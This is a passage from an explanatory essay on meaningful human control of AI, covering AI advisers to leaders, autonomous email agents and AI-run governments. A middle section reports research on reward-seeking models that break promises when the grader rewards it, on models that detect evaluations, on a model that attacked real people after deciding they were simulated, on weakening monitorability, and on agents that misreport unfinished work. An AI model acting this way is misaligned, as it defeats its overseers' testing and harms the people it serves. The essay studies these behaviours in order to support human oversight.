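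| Whether the enemy could take over its software | Whether an enemy could have corrupted its data, and what influence its supplier has |
| How well its operators are trained | Whether her advisers know its weaknesses and what they asked it |

Ines would also need to know how the system defines success and which options it left out, neither of which has an equivalent on Saxon's list. If the system leaves out a mediation plan, she can't see the omission the way a general can see that a weapon has hit the wrong building.

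Erskine and Miller cite the view that no single human can understand and oversee complex AI systems, but tracing doesn't require knowledge of the inner mechanism. Doctors can prescribe lithium without such knowledge because trials have shown that it works. Ines has no comparable trials, because major wars are rare and differ greatly. Success in predicting minor border clashes may be weak evidence of how the system would perform in a nuclear crisis. She could learn how well it finds tanks in photographs, but probably not how good its advice on war is.

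The policy report offers some practical help. Deeks recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose their data, training methods and known limits, and also recommends better protection against corrupted data. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear politics, would restrict the tasks for which governments use AI-assisted warnings. A leader needs to know less about a system that only plans evasive manoeuvres than about one that recommends a strike.

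In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body whose members could take responsibility for decisions that nobody can attribute to a machine or any one person. Such a body could question suppliers and warn the leader about a system's faults. But taking responsibility doesn't by itself give anyone the necessary knowledge. If the body understood the system and Ines alone decided on war, knowledge and authority would again lie with different people. The body would need to brief her before she saw the options and be able to withhold the advice of any system it didn't trust.

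The size of government makes this harder. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each use their own AI and send the president conflicting assessments. They see this as an extra burden on a leader in a crisis. Conflicting assessments could also protect the leader, because they would show that the answer depends on how each system frames the problem. This protection would be weak if the systems used the same data or came from the same supplier.

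### Have human advisers not always done this?

Leaders have always taken some of their aims from other people. A general may present three military plans because generals know how to make military plans, and a foreign minister may describe every dispute as a matter for talks. Leaders made the mistakes in Vietnam without advice from AI. One could object, then, that if advice that forms a leader's reasons rules out control, no leader has ever been in control of a war.

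The objection is right that influence alone cannot be the problem. But leaders usually know something about where a human adviser's advice comes from. Ines knows that her general has spent 30 years in the army and that the navy wants a larger budget. She can ask the general what he would do if the fishermen were all that mattered, and he will have to answer for his advice if it leads to disaster. An AI system has no career to lose if its advice is bad, and even the people who built it may not know its biases.

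Human advisers also disagree with each other. If the general, the foreign minister and the intelligence chief all prepare with the same AI system, they may arrive with the same assumptions, and Ines could mistake their agreement for three independent opinions. Renic calls for keeping some "slack" in decision-making, meaning time and space to weigh political and moral questions. This would help only if the people using that time had sources of ideas other than the system.

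A government could test an AI adviser for tracking more thoroughly than it has ever tested a human one. Ines's staff can restart a program and give it the same facts with a new aim as often as they like, whereas a general who has recommended a blockade will remember it and may defend it when she asks about a different aim. For the test results to mean anything, Ines and her ministers would have to write down what they wanted before they read the first list of options.

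## Do the conditions hold for AI agents that act for long periods unsupervised?

Ines could at least read the list of options before anyone acted on it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without approval for each, so people who use one give up most of that chance. The agent may have sent a hundred messages by the time its user looks. Baum and colleagues have worked out in detail what tracking and tracing would require of such a system and its user.

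### Small steps that add up

The software that manages the research-group head's correspondence is such an agent. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours. Checking each one for a minute would take her more than five hours a day, and she might as well write the replies herself. So she looks only at the weekly totals, which show that the agent declined 18 of 50 requests for meetings, a number that seems reasonable for a busy person. The totals don't show that it declined 10 of the 12 requests from students.

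Each refusal had a sensible reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, when a journalist or a collaborator has already taken the slot. The professor would have approved most of these refusals one at a time, yet she would be dismayed to learn that her students had hardly seen her. Similarly, the agent may have a fair reason each time it forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen messages it has shared the manuscript much more widely than she would allow.

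The agent responds to proximal reasons (this slot is taken) but misses a distal one (students depend on the professor's time). Tracing also becomes harder, because nobody decided to neglect the students. The only human decisions were those the professor made when she set up the agent.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues build on the work of Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning what to do, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning for next time. Monitoring suffers most as automation increases, partly because people's attention drifts, so Baum and colleagues want the supervisor to put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and into learning afterwards. They call this anticipatory oversight, and it supplements intervention during the work.

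Managers have long delegated in a similar way, by setting goals and limits and judging the results. But the professor can't rely on an agent to pick up her distal reasons the way human staff do, so she has to state them before it starts.

Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda, a structured statement of the conditions under which the agent may act for her. It has four kinds of content. The examples in the table are invented.

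| Content | What it covers | Example for the professor's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Answer routine mail within a day; supervision comes before interviews |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and contacts are allowed | Decline meetings, but never send out unpublished work |
| Considerations | Values, duties and norms for cases the rules don't settle | Students depend on her time more than journalists do |
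| Escalation triggers | When to hand the matter back to a person | The agent is unsure, the request is unusual, or it has refused one group often |

The considerations matter because most rules have exceptions nobody thought of. For example, the professor might let the agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists. That permission should not apply when a long-standing collaborator writes to her in his other job as a journalist. She could add that exception, but there will be others. Baum and colleagues therefore describe the agenda as a body of reasons that further facts can outweigh or cancel, rather than a closed list of rules.

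This is difficult because the agent has to notice that the journalist is also a collaborator. Baum and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which language models reasoned well about ready-made moral examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from many others. Newer models may do better, but the professor can't assume that her agent will apply a consideration correctly just because it can discuss it intelligently.

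An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can make the agent responsive to the reasons in the agenda, and engineers can build limits into the agent's software or restrict from outside which files and networks it can reach. With any combination of these methods, the tracking condition holds only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes.

The agenda also commits the professor, because once she has written that supervision comes first, her students can hold her to it. This is better than the usual arrangement, in which an owner keeps her priorities only in her head and can change them after a complaint.

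### Specification, action and inspection

A professor could not write a complete agenda at the first attempt, so Baum and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, she writes or revises the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated messages. In the action phase, the agent works on its own within the agenda's limits. In the inspection phase, she reads the record of what the agent did and looks for patterns. They call it a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

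Inspection can show the professor a commitment she had never thought to write down, such as her duty to students, or cases in which the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. It also lets other people object. A student might point out that the agent treats a message without a formal title as unimportant, which the professor would probably not have noticed. She might check some records daily and longer patterns every few months, and she would rethink the whole agenda if her job changed.

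To make this possible, the software must be able to represent reasons with exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and put revisions into effect before the next inspection. The professor could not use a million machine-readable justifications, even if every one were accurate.

Baum and colleagues doubt that current systems meet these requirements. They cite a study in which testers probed live agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported unfinished tasks as finished. They conclude that organisations should put off high-risk uses until the requirements can be met. The conclusion is demanding, but it follows from the tracking condition, since an organisation that cannot read an agent's record or correct its agenda cannot keep the agent responsive to the organisation's reasons. The case for waiting is weaker for low-risk uses, such as booking meeting rooms.

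The cycle also takes time. Baum and colleagues admit that it will fail in practice if the person in charge gets no support, even if the software is sound. An employer that introduces agents to cut staff may be tempted to cut inspection hours first.

### Four kinds of failure

When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues ask where in the cycle it happened, because that helps show who must answer for it.

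| Failure | What happened | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda left out something that the person's role required | The person who set the agenda |
| Translation | The software could not turn the agenda into a form the agent could use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent did not act on the agenda while it worked | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compared the record with the agenda | The person who set the agenda, or the provider if the record was unreadable |

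Any of the four could explain the neglected students. The professor may have forgotten to mention supervision. She may have mentioned it, but the software reduced her sentence to a filter for the word "supervision", which few students use. The agent may have had the right instruction and not followed it. Or the neglect may have continued for months because she never checked.

All of these look the same to a student. Rerunning the agent on the same week's messages, with a clear sentence about supervision added to the agenda, can help tell some of them apart. If the agent now accepts most of the students, the original agenda was probably at fault. If it still turns them away, the software is more likely at fault.

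### Strict moral answerability

But suppose the professor wrote a good agenda, inspected the records carefully and revised the agenda when she should have. A confidential draft still leaks, through an exchange unlike any the agent had handled before. She was not at fault and could not have foreseen this leak, so on many accounts of responsibility nobody is responsible for it.

Baum and colleagues disagree. They apply strict moral answerability, an idea that one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier. Even if the professor did nothing wrong, she owes an explanation to the people whose interests the agenda was supposed to protect, such as the collaborator who wrote the draft. The word "strict" comes from law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence.

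The professor can be answerable in this sense without being to blame. She might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it. She might offer an excuse, conceding that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. She might also show that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If she can do none of these, she can still apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

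The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that an unforeseeable leak gives no such opportunity. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The professor had no chance to stop this particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general. Writing the agenda was one such precaution, and each inspection was another.

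The argument resembles tracing the drunk driver's responsibility to his decision to drink, except that the professor's earlier conduct was faultless, so she owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. This seems right. If a careful owner's dog slips a sound lead and bites somebody, most people would expect the owner to explain and apologise, and would think badly of her if she walked on because the lead had been in good condition.

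Strict answerability guarantees that somebody owes an account, but not that the account will be any good. Baum and colleagues say that the collaborator's claim survives even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the draft. In that case the professor can describe her agenda and express regret, but the collaborator still won't know why it was sent. Strict answerability therefore meets only the part of the tracing condition that concerns answerability, and the part about understanding still depends on the agenda and the inspections.

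The provider may be answerable for the same leak. Baum and colleagues hold that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so the provider's share does not reduce the professor's, and each owes a full account. They treat the order in which people should make their demands as a practical question of governance, and compensation as a separate matter. On their view, neither party can use the other's responsibility as an excuse, but the collaborator may still receive two explanations and no remedy.

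### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Moral luck is the puzzle that people judge others partly by results that depend on chance. For example, two professors might write the same agenda, but only one happens to receive the strange message that leads to a leak.

Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts this luck rather than removing it. The luck now lies in whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that came up, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well on one occasion. They deny that this puts a professor at fault merely for being unlucky. Both professors are answerable for what their agents do, but the unlucky one can give an excuse if she could not have foreseen the problem.

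The reply works for blame, provided that whoever judges the agenda considers what the professor could have known when she wrote it. This is hard, because a gap in the agenda looks obvious once something has gone wrong because of it. Dated versions of the agenda and records of each inspection would help. The reply does less about the burden of answering, since nobody will ask the lucky professor for an explanation when nothing has gone wrong. Baum and colleagues say that accepting some luck is part of having a role. This is fair to a professor who chose to use an agent, but less fair to a junior employee whose company gave her one and dictated most of its agenda.

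A second objection is that agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions may create an illusion of control, since an organisation could produce all of these without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues answer that their account makes the illusion easier to recognise. A genuine agenda contains reasons and exceptions, a genuine inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the person in charge remains answerable whether or not she carried out the formal steps. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion.

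The concession is necessary because a consultant could write a subtle and humane agenda for an agent that ignores it, and a manager who fears being held responsible for failures may just order more paperwork. A better safeguard would be to have someone outside the project change the agenda and check that the agent's behaviour changes with it. That check depends on the quality of its tests, which recent experiments give some reason to worry about.

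### Whose reasons does a trained model follow?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the model's output, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what users want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned. The husky classifier had the same problem, because the animals and backgrounds in its training images always went together.

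In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI company OpenAI, found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. They made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader preferred one harmless programming style and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader.

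The test works only if the two parties disagree. When the researchers changed only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it, so a change in style could have been a response to what the users seemed to want. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no example of AI behavior to imitate.

To check the method, the researchers first tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader over users, leadership and, as a comparison, European law as training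 progressed. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which later turned out to be necessary for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

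| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model kept its promises mainly when it expected the grader to reward that. In the middle column of results, where the grader rewards honesty, training reduced broken promises from 24% of cases to 9%, which on its own would suggest that the model had become more trustworthy. The other column shows that the leadership's wish for honesty made little difference when the grader rewarded something else, so the model was not tracking that wish. The researchers found a similar pattern when the model had to choose whether to falsify reports.

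An agent trained like this could follow the professor's agenda perfectly as long as it expected somebody to score its compliance. The experiment does not show that agents on the market behave this way. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and released models normally also receive safety training. The documents may also have affected the model in other ways. For example, both versions reduced promise-breaking at the early stage, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. But the study does show that testers can't tell whose reasons a model follows from its good conduct under a grader, and that they can learn more by putting the parties in conflict.

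### When a model suspects a test

Testers face a further problem if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

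Suppose an agent always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If testers run it 500 times and it suspects a test in 480 of those runs, only the other 20 can reveal the problem. On average, the agent will misbehave in two of those 20, and there is about a 12% chance that it will misbehave in none. Even two failures in 500 runs would suggest a failure rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 10% whenever the agent doesn't suspect a test.

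The 96% figure alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this invented agent, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. The model might also suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, which would make the tests a better guide to its behavior there. The important question is whether the suspicion changes what the model does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls a model "evaluation invariant" if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and found that in 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the suspicion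 made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an outsider can't correct the test results for the effect of the suspicion.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can make an agent behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. It could therefore state a reason against the attack without responding to it, so asking an agent about its values is a poor test of tracking. The paper reports similar results in models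 from other companies, and advises testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is unreal.

Inspecting what an agent did in real use avoids part of this problem. But it depends on records that reveal why the agent acted, and those may be getting less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other software can read it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. If an agent can do that much without writing anything down, the professor may find a record of what it did with little explanation of why. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,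 2026), the technical paper behind the study, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Tests can show that an agent meets the tracking condition in untested situations only if there is separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required a system to be *verifiably* responsive to human reasons, so an agent might meet the rest of their definition and still fail because its responsiveness can't be verified.

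### Teams of agents

Organisations increasingly give a large task to several agents that divide it among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

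The agents could not both treat 95% of sepsis patients and stay within the cost limit. The test data contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 per patient. Reaching 95% meant treating 27 patients, which averaged $1,080 across all 100 and exceeded the limit. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice, and a missed case was fatal.

In each team, an AI project manager divided the work among eight AI programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was on average about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when one agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the gap did not simply grow with ability. Testing a single agent is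 therefore a poor way to predict how a team of them will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as outside their assignment. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

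Naming one programmer agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis task, it clearly helped with three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written statement of the safety requirements from the project manager. With every model, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent or above it.

The safety lead in this experiment was an AI agent, so the finding bears on human responsibility only by analogy. An AI lead can't deserve blame or owe a patient's family an explanation in the way a person can, and naming an AI lead doesn't help meet the tracing condition. The agents may also have kept to their assignments because developers train models to follow instructions closely, which isn't usually why people leave a problem to their colleagues. All the models came from one company.

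The analogy is still suggestive. The programmers and commanders in the weapons example each left the problem to the other, and so did the two Australian departments behind Robodebt. In the experiment, a general duty on everyone failed, while a specific duty with the authority to act on it mostly succeeded. That fits the requirement that at least one person have both the knowledge and the responsibility. The experiment did not test whether naming a human lead over a team of agents would work as well.

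Baum and colleagues leave for later work the more complicated case in which agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four everyday situations in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget. For the food order, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped more.

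Each of these users could have written a sensible agenda and inspected the results. If 50 caseworkers in a housing office each had an agent competing for the same empty flats, every agent might track its own caseworker's reasons without the overall allocation tracking anyone's. The office would need someone with authority over how the agents interact and access to records from all 50.

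## Could a government run by AI be under meaningful human control?

A housing office with 50 competing agents needs somebody with authority over all of them. A state that used AI to run its taxes, benefits and police would need the same. No country is run this way, but tracking and tracing can be applied to a whole government because they refer only to a system and the people around it.

### Four invented governments

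Suppose AI agents run a country. They draft the budget, collect taxes, pay benefits and tell the police where to patrol. A ruler, Marta, has final authority, and she decides that hospitals in poor districts should come before new motorways. Whether this government is under meaningful human control depends on whether the state changes what it does to match her decision, and on whether anyone understands what the AI can do and knows they will have to answer for it.

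| | The AI follows Marta's reasons | The AI does not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody understands it and is answerable** | Both conditions hold. Marta governs. | Only tracing holds. Somebody can answer for the state, but nobody steers it. |
| **Nobody does** | Only tracking holds. Marta steers, but can't foresee or explain what the state does. | Neither condition holds. No person governs. |

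In the top left-hand government, Marta is the one who knows beforehand which motorways will stop and how often the AI gets its cost estimates wrong. She also understands that people may fairly blame her. This government is much like an ordinary one with an unusually obedient civil service.

In the government below it, the hospitals also get their money, but nobody could have predicted that the AI would sell a port to raise it. Marta has no objection, but she hears about the sale on the news and can't tell the dockworkers why the AI chose their port. Tracking without tracing is probably rarer than the table suggests, because tracking has to be verifiable. People who have tested how the AI responds to many different instructions already know much of what tracing requires, though they may still assume that someone else will answer for the results.

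In the top right-hand government, the motorways go ahead. The chief engineer, Oskar, knows exactly what the AI will do because he helped the previous ruler lock in its priorities for 30 years, and he accepts that people may blame him. But neither he nor Marta can change the priorities now. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails the tracking condition to a person acting under the influence of drugs or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) add that locking in a technical system this way wrongs later citizens, who had no part in the decision and can't readily reverse it.

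If neither condition holds, the motorways go ahead and nobody can explain why. An election could replace Marta without changing anything else. No human would control the government, even if the roads were excellent and people were content.

Real governments would fall between these four. If Marta changed her mind about 20 matters in a year and the state followed her on 19, its success rate would be 95%, but that would hardly be reassuring if the exception were whether to hold an election. She might also understand the benefits software well and the police software hardly at all. An AI adviser can also supply a leader's aims. If the AI's own briefings had persuaded her to put hospitals first, the match between her wishes and its actions would be little evidence that she controlled it.

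### A despot with an obedient state

The table doesn't show that Marta ought to be in charge. Suppose Viktor has seized power and wants his critics in prison. The AI finds them and the police arrest them. When he changes his mind about one of them, the police let her go, so the tracking condition holds. The tracing condition also holds, because he has studied the AI closely and knows that decent people would condemn him for using it.

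Tracing requires Viktor to know that people may fairly blame him, but it doesn't require that they can act on that blame, and his police make sure they can't. Engin and colleagues set a higher standard, under which someone is accountable only if others can punish, remove or overrule them.

Better control could even make Viktor's rule worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers to shoot and clerks to keep the lists, and some of these people refuse, delay or warn the victims. A state that responded perfectly to Viktor would have no such people. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), in *Self-governing systems*, cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1954 warning that a group of people might use governing machines "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". They ask whether an AI that supervises people works for those people or for someone else who wants to control them. An AI could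 meet the tracking condition in either case.

The simplest reply is that the two conditions were only meant to be necessary, not sufficient. This clears the theory of a mistake but doesn't remove the practical danger, because Viktor could truthfully announce that his state is under meaningful human control, and many people would be reassured.

A more ambitious reply is to count as *relevant* moral reasons only those that citizens could accept. Viktor's wish to silence his critics would not qualify, so his state would fail the tracking condition. This goes further than requiring a public system to track the law, which would not protect citizens from Viktor because he writes the law.

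The restriction gives the right result but creates other problems. It would reverse the verdict on the unlawful commander, whose weapon was supposed to be under her control even though her reasons were bad. People also disagree about what citizens could accept, so they would disagree about whether a government was under control. And an inspector who found that the AI obeyed Viktor in everything would have to report a loss of human control, even though the danger is that one human has so much of it. It seems clearer to ask who controls the state and, separately, whether they have any right to. Engin and colleagues similarly separate a state's ability to govern from its legitimacy. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency", which describes Viktor's government well.

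### Does "at least one human" favour one-person rule?

Tracing requires at least one suitable person, and such a person is easiest to find where one person decides everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a case in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. Every official in Viktor's state is in something like Jim's position, and responsibility for what they do traces back to Viktor.

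A democracy divides knowledge and authority on purpose. Parliament passes the law, a ministry buys the software, an agency runs it and a court reviews the results, and each may understand only its own part. A democracy may therefore look worse than a dictatorship if judged by the tracing condition alone, and a reformer trying to improve its score might be tempted to put one powerful office in charge of everything.

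One reply is that the condition applies to each system and sets only a minimum. One named official for the benefits software and another for the police software would satisfy it without giving anybody power over the whole state. Viktor may also meet the condition less well than he seems to. He easily meets the half about answerability, but he would struggle to understand every system in a modern state, and his subordinates have good reason to hide failures from him. These obstacles would be a weaker safeguard, though, if an AI could give him honest and readable reports.

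The condition must also lead to the right person. Engin and colleagues give a British example. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that govern AI in their hospitals. A minister in London might fully understand such a system and accept responsibility for it without a democratic mandate over Scottish hospitals. Engin and colleagues think authority must trace to the level of government that holds the mandate. Under that requirement, the democracy no longer looks worse than Viktor's state, because his authority traces only to himself.

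### When each system passes and the whole fails

Now suppose a democracy has three well-run systems, for tax, benefits and policing, each with a minister who understands it. Lena, a single mother, is offered extra work. For every additional €100 she earns, she would pay €30 in tax and lose €75 in benefits, leaving her €5 worse off. She turns the work down and falls behind on a parking fine. The police system sends patrols to districts with many unpaid fines, where they write more tickets and make her district look even worse.

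Each minister could defend the system in their charge. The tax rate is moderate, benefits go to people with low incomes, and patrols go where people ignore fines. Each system responds to its minister's reasons. But nobody decided that Lena should lose money by working or that her district should get more tickets because it already had many.

Engin and colleagues describe a similar problem within single systems. A benefits program may disadvantage a particular group even if people can challenge each of its decisions, and the disadvantage shows only when somebody looks at thousands of decisions together. A policing program that learns from its own results can entrench a pattern over several years. Appeals are little help because any single decision may be correct.

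The best reply is to apply the conditions to the state as a whole, as the theory allows. The state fails the tracking condition even though each of the three systems passes, because together they do not respond to anyone's reasons about how families like Lena's should live. That is the right verdict, and it shows that the state lacks someone whose job covers the systems' combined effect.

Governments had this problem long before AI, since benefit rules written by different departments have often made work unprofitable. Software could help, because officials could run a thousand invented families through all three systems before changing any of them. That would have exposed Lena's loss of €5. But a single office that ran all three systems to coordinate them would be a step towards Viktor's kind of state. A body that could examine every system and order changes, but couldn't operate any of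 them, would be safer.

### Individual control and control by society

These difficulties arise because "meaningful human control" covers two ideals, which Abbink and colleagues distinguish. The moral ideal is that individuals keep control and responsibility within a complex technical system. The political ideal is that society keeps some control over how technology develops. The political ideal is a response to technological determinism, the doctrine that technology is the main force shaping how people live together. The doctrine's best-known slogan is Marx's line that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists.

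Tracking and tracing were designed mainly for the moral ideal, and a state can achieve either ideal without the other. Every official might understand and steer the software they use, in a country that never debated whether to use it. Or voters in a fair and well-informed referendum might approve an AI budget system that no individual understands. They would have exercised social control only on the day of the vote, and nobody could then explain what the system did with their money.

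In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives a real case where holding individuals to account is not enough. Officials in Kentucky withdrew an automated fraud detection system that made many errors, but social work there remained automated and its staff less skilled. No single decision had caused this, so there was none to appeal. He also objects that current rules rarely let the public decide whether the state should use AI at all in an area such as child protection.

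### Decisions that only people may take

One way to supply what is missing is to keep some decisions away from AI altogether. Engin and colleagues use the term "non-delegable core" for decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Their examples include bail, welfare and taking a child into care. An accountable person has to take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough.

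This is stricter than tracing, which can lead back to a choice somebody made months earlier. It also rests on a different argument from older warnings, such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open how good AI might become at such decisions, but argue that a program can't bear responsibility for them.

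They consider three objections. One is that people wrote the rules the AI applies, so its decisions are really human ones. They answer that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate. This is convincing for cases that need fresh moral judgement, but less so for the rest of their list. Suspending a driving licence after a fixed number of offences is coercive, but a legislature can fully specify the rule for it in advance.

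A second AI could also check the first and catch mistakes. Engin and colleagues object that this makes the chain longer without bringing it to a person, and they are right about responsibility.

The objection they find strongest is that AI may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say it improves the system's decisions, not human accountability for them. For someone wrongly refused asylum, however, an accurate decision may matter more than an accountable official. If AI came to make far fewer mistakes than officials, a state that kept these decisions human would be accepting extra errors for the sake of accountability, and would have to justify that to the people harmed by them.

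Cost is a smaller obstacle than getting officials to exercise their own judgment. If a country took two million such welfare decisions a year, about 625 officials working 1,600 hours each could spend half an hour on every one. But Engin and colleagues describe a paradox in which the better an AI performs, the less reason an official has to disagree with it, and the stronger the pressure to defer. They think only institutional design can resist that pressure, but leave open where the core begins in each area of government.

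Reserving a core of decisions for humans would not by itself restrain Viktor, because he could sign every arrest warrant personally. It does more to address the combined effect of many decisions, because Engin and colleagues extend the core to patterns such as the way millions of small choices about online content can narrow public debate. No person can be present at every choice, so they call for an institution that watches the pattern continuously and has the power to correct it.

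### A separate power to oversee the state's AI

Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows his design for such an institution from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a "control" branch as one of five branches of government. Sun worried that a legislature would overuse the power to impeach officials when its majority opposed the president, and would never use it otherwise. Taiwan adopted part of Sun's plan. Its Control Yuan can impeach and censure officials, carry out audits and require corrective measures.

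Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a body that could, within fixed limits, stop a government AI system, restrict its use or have it altered. A country that didn't want to rewrite its constitution could create an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be dismissed only for good cause. He would also require a specific law before the state uses a predictive system, so that a ministry could not buy one the way it buys word-processing software. The state would have to tell citizens that each such system exists, including those used for national security, though some details could stay secret.

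This fits Lena's case well. A control branch could examine the tax, benefits and police systems together and order a ministry to change its rules, without running the systems itself. It would also give a democracy people who understand AI across departments without putting them in command of it.

The board would be a weaker defence against a ruler like Viktor, who would try to dismiss it or fill it with friends. Its protection depends on being set up before somebody like him takes power and on being hard to abolish. It would also need engineers and access to the software. Engin and colleagues point out that before 2008, regulators made banks disclose their internal risk models but often lacked the skill to judge them. They also warn that a parliament that reviews AI once a session is relying on outdated information, since the systems may have changed many times between reviews.

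### Degrees of democratic control

Overseers can check whether an AI follows the rules, but someone still has to choose them. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much of that choice has passed from a single authority, such as a company or a government, to a democratic process. They took some inspiration from the levels engineers use to describe how much control has passed from the driver to a self-driving car. The examples in the table are invented and concern a rule about when benefits software may stop a payment.

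| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ministers write the rule |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' assembly gives advice, and ministers interpret it |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision that applies unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | The assembly writes the rule, and ministers may veto it on grounds published beforehand |
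| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly's rule applies if it is lawful and workable |
| 4 | Starts automatically in conditions agreed in advance | A new assembly meets whenever the office replaces the software |
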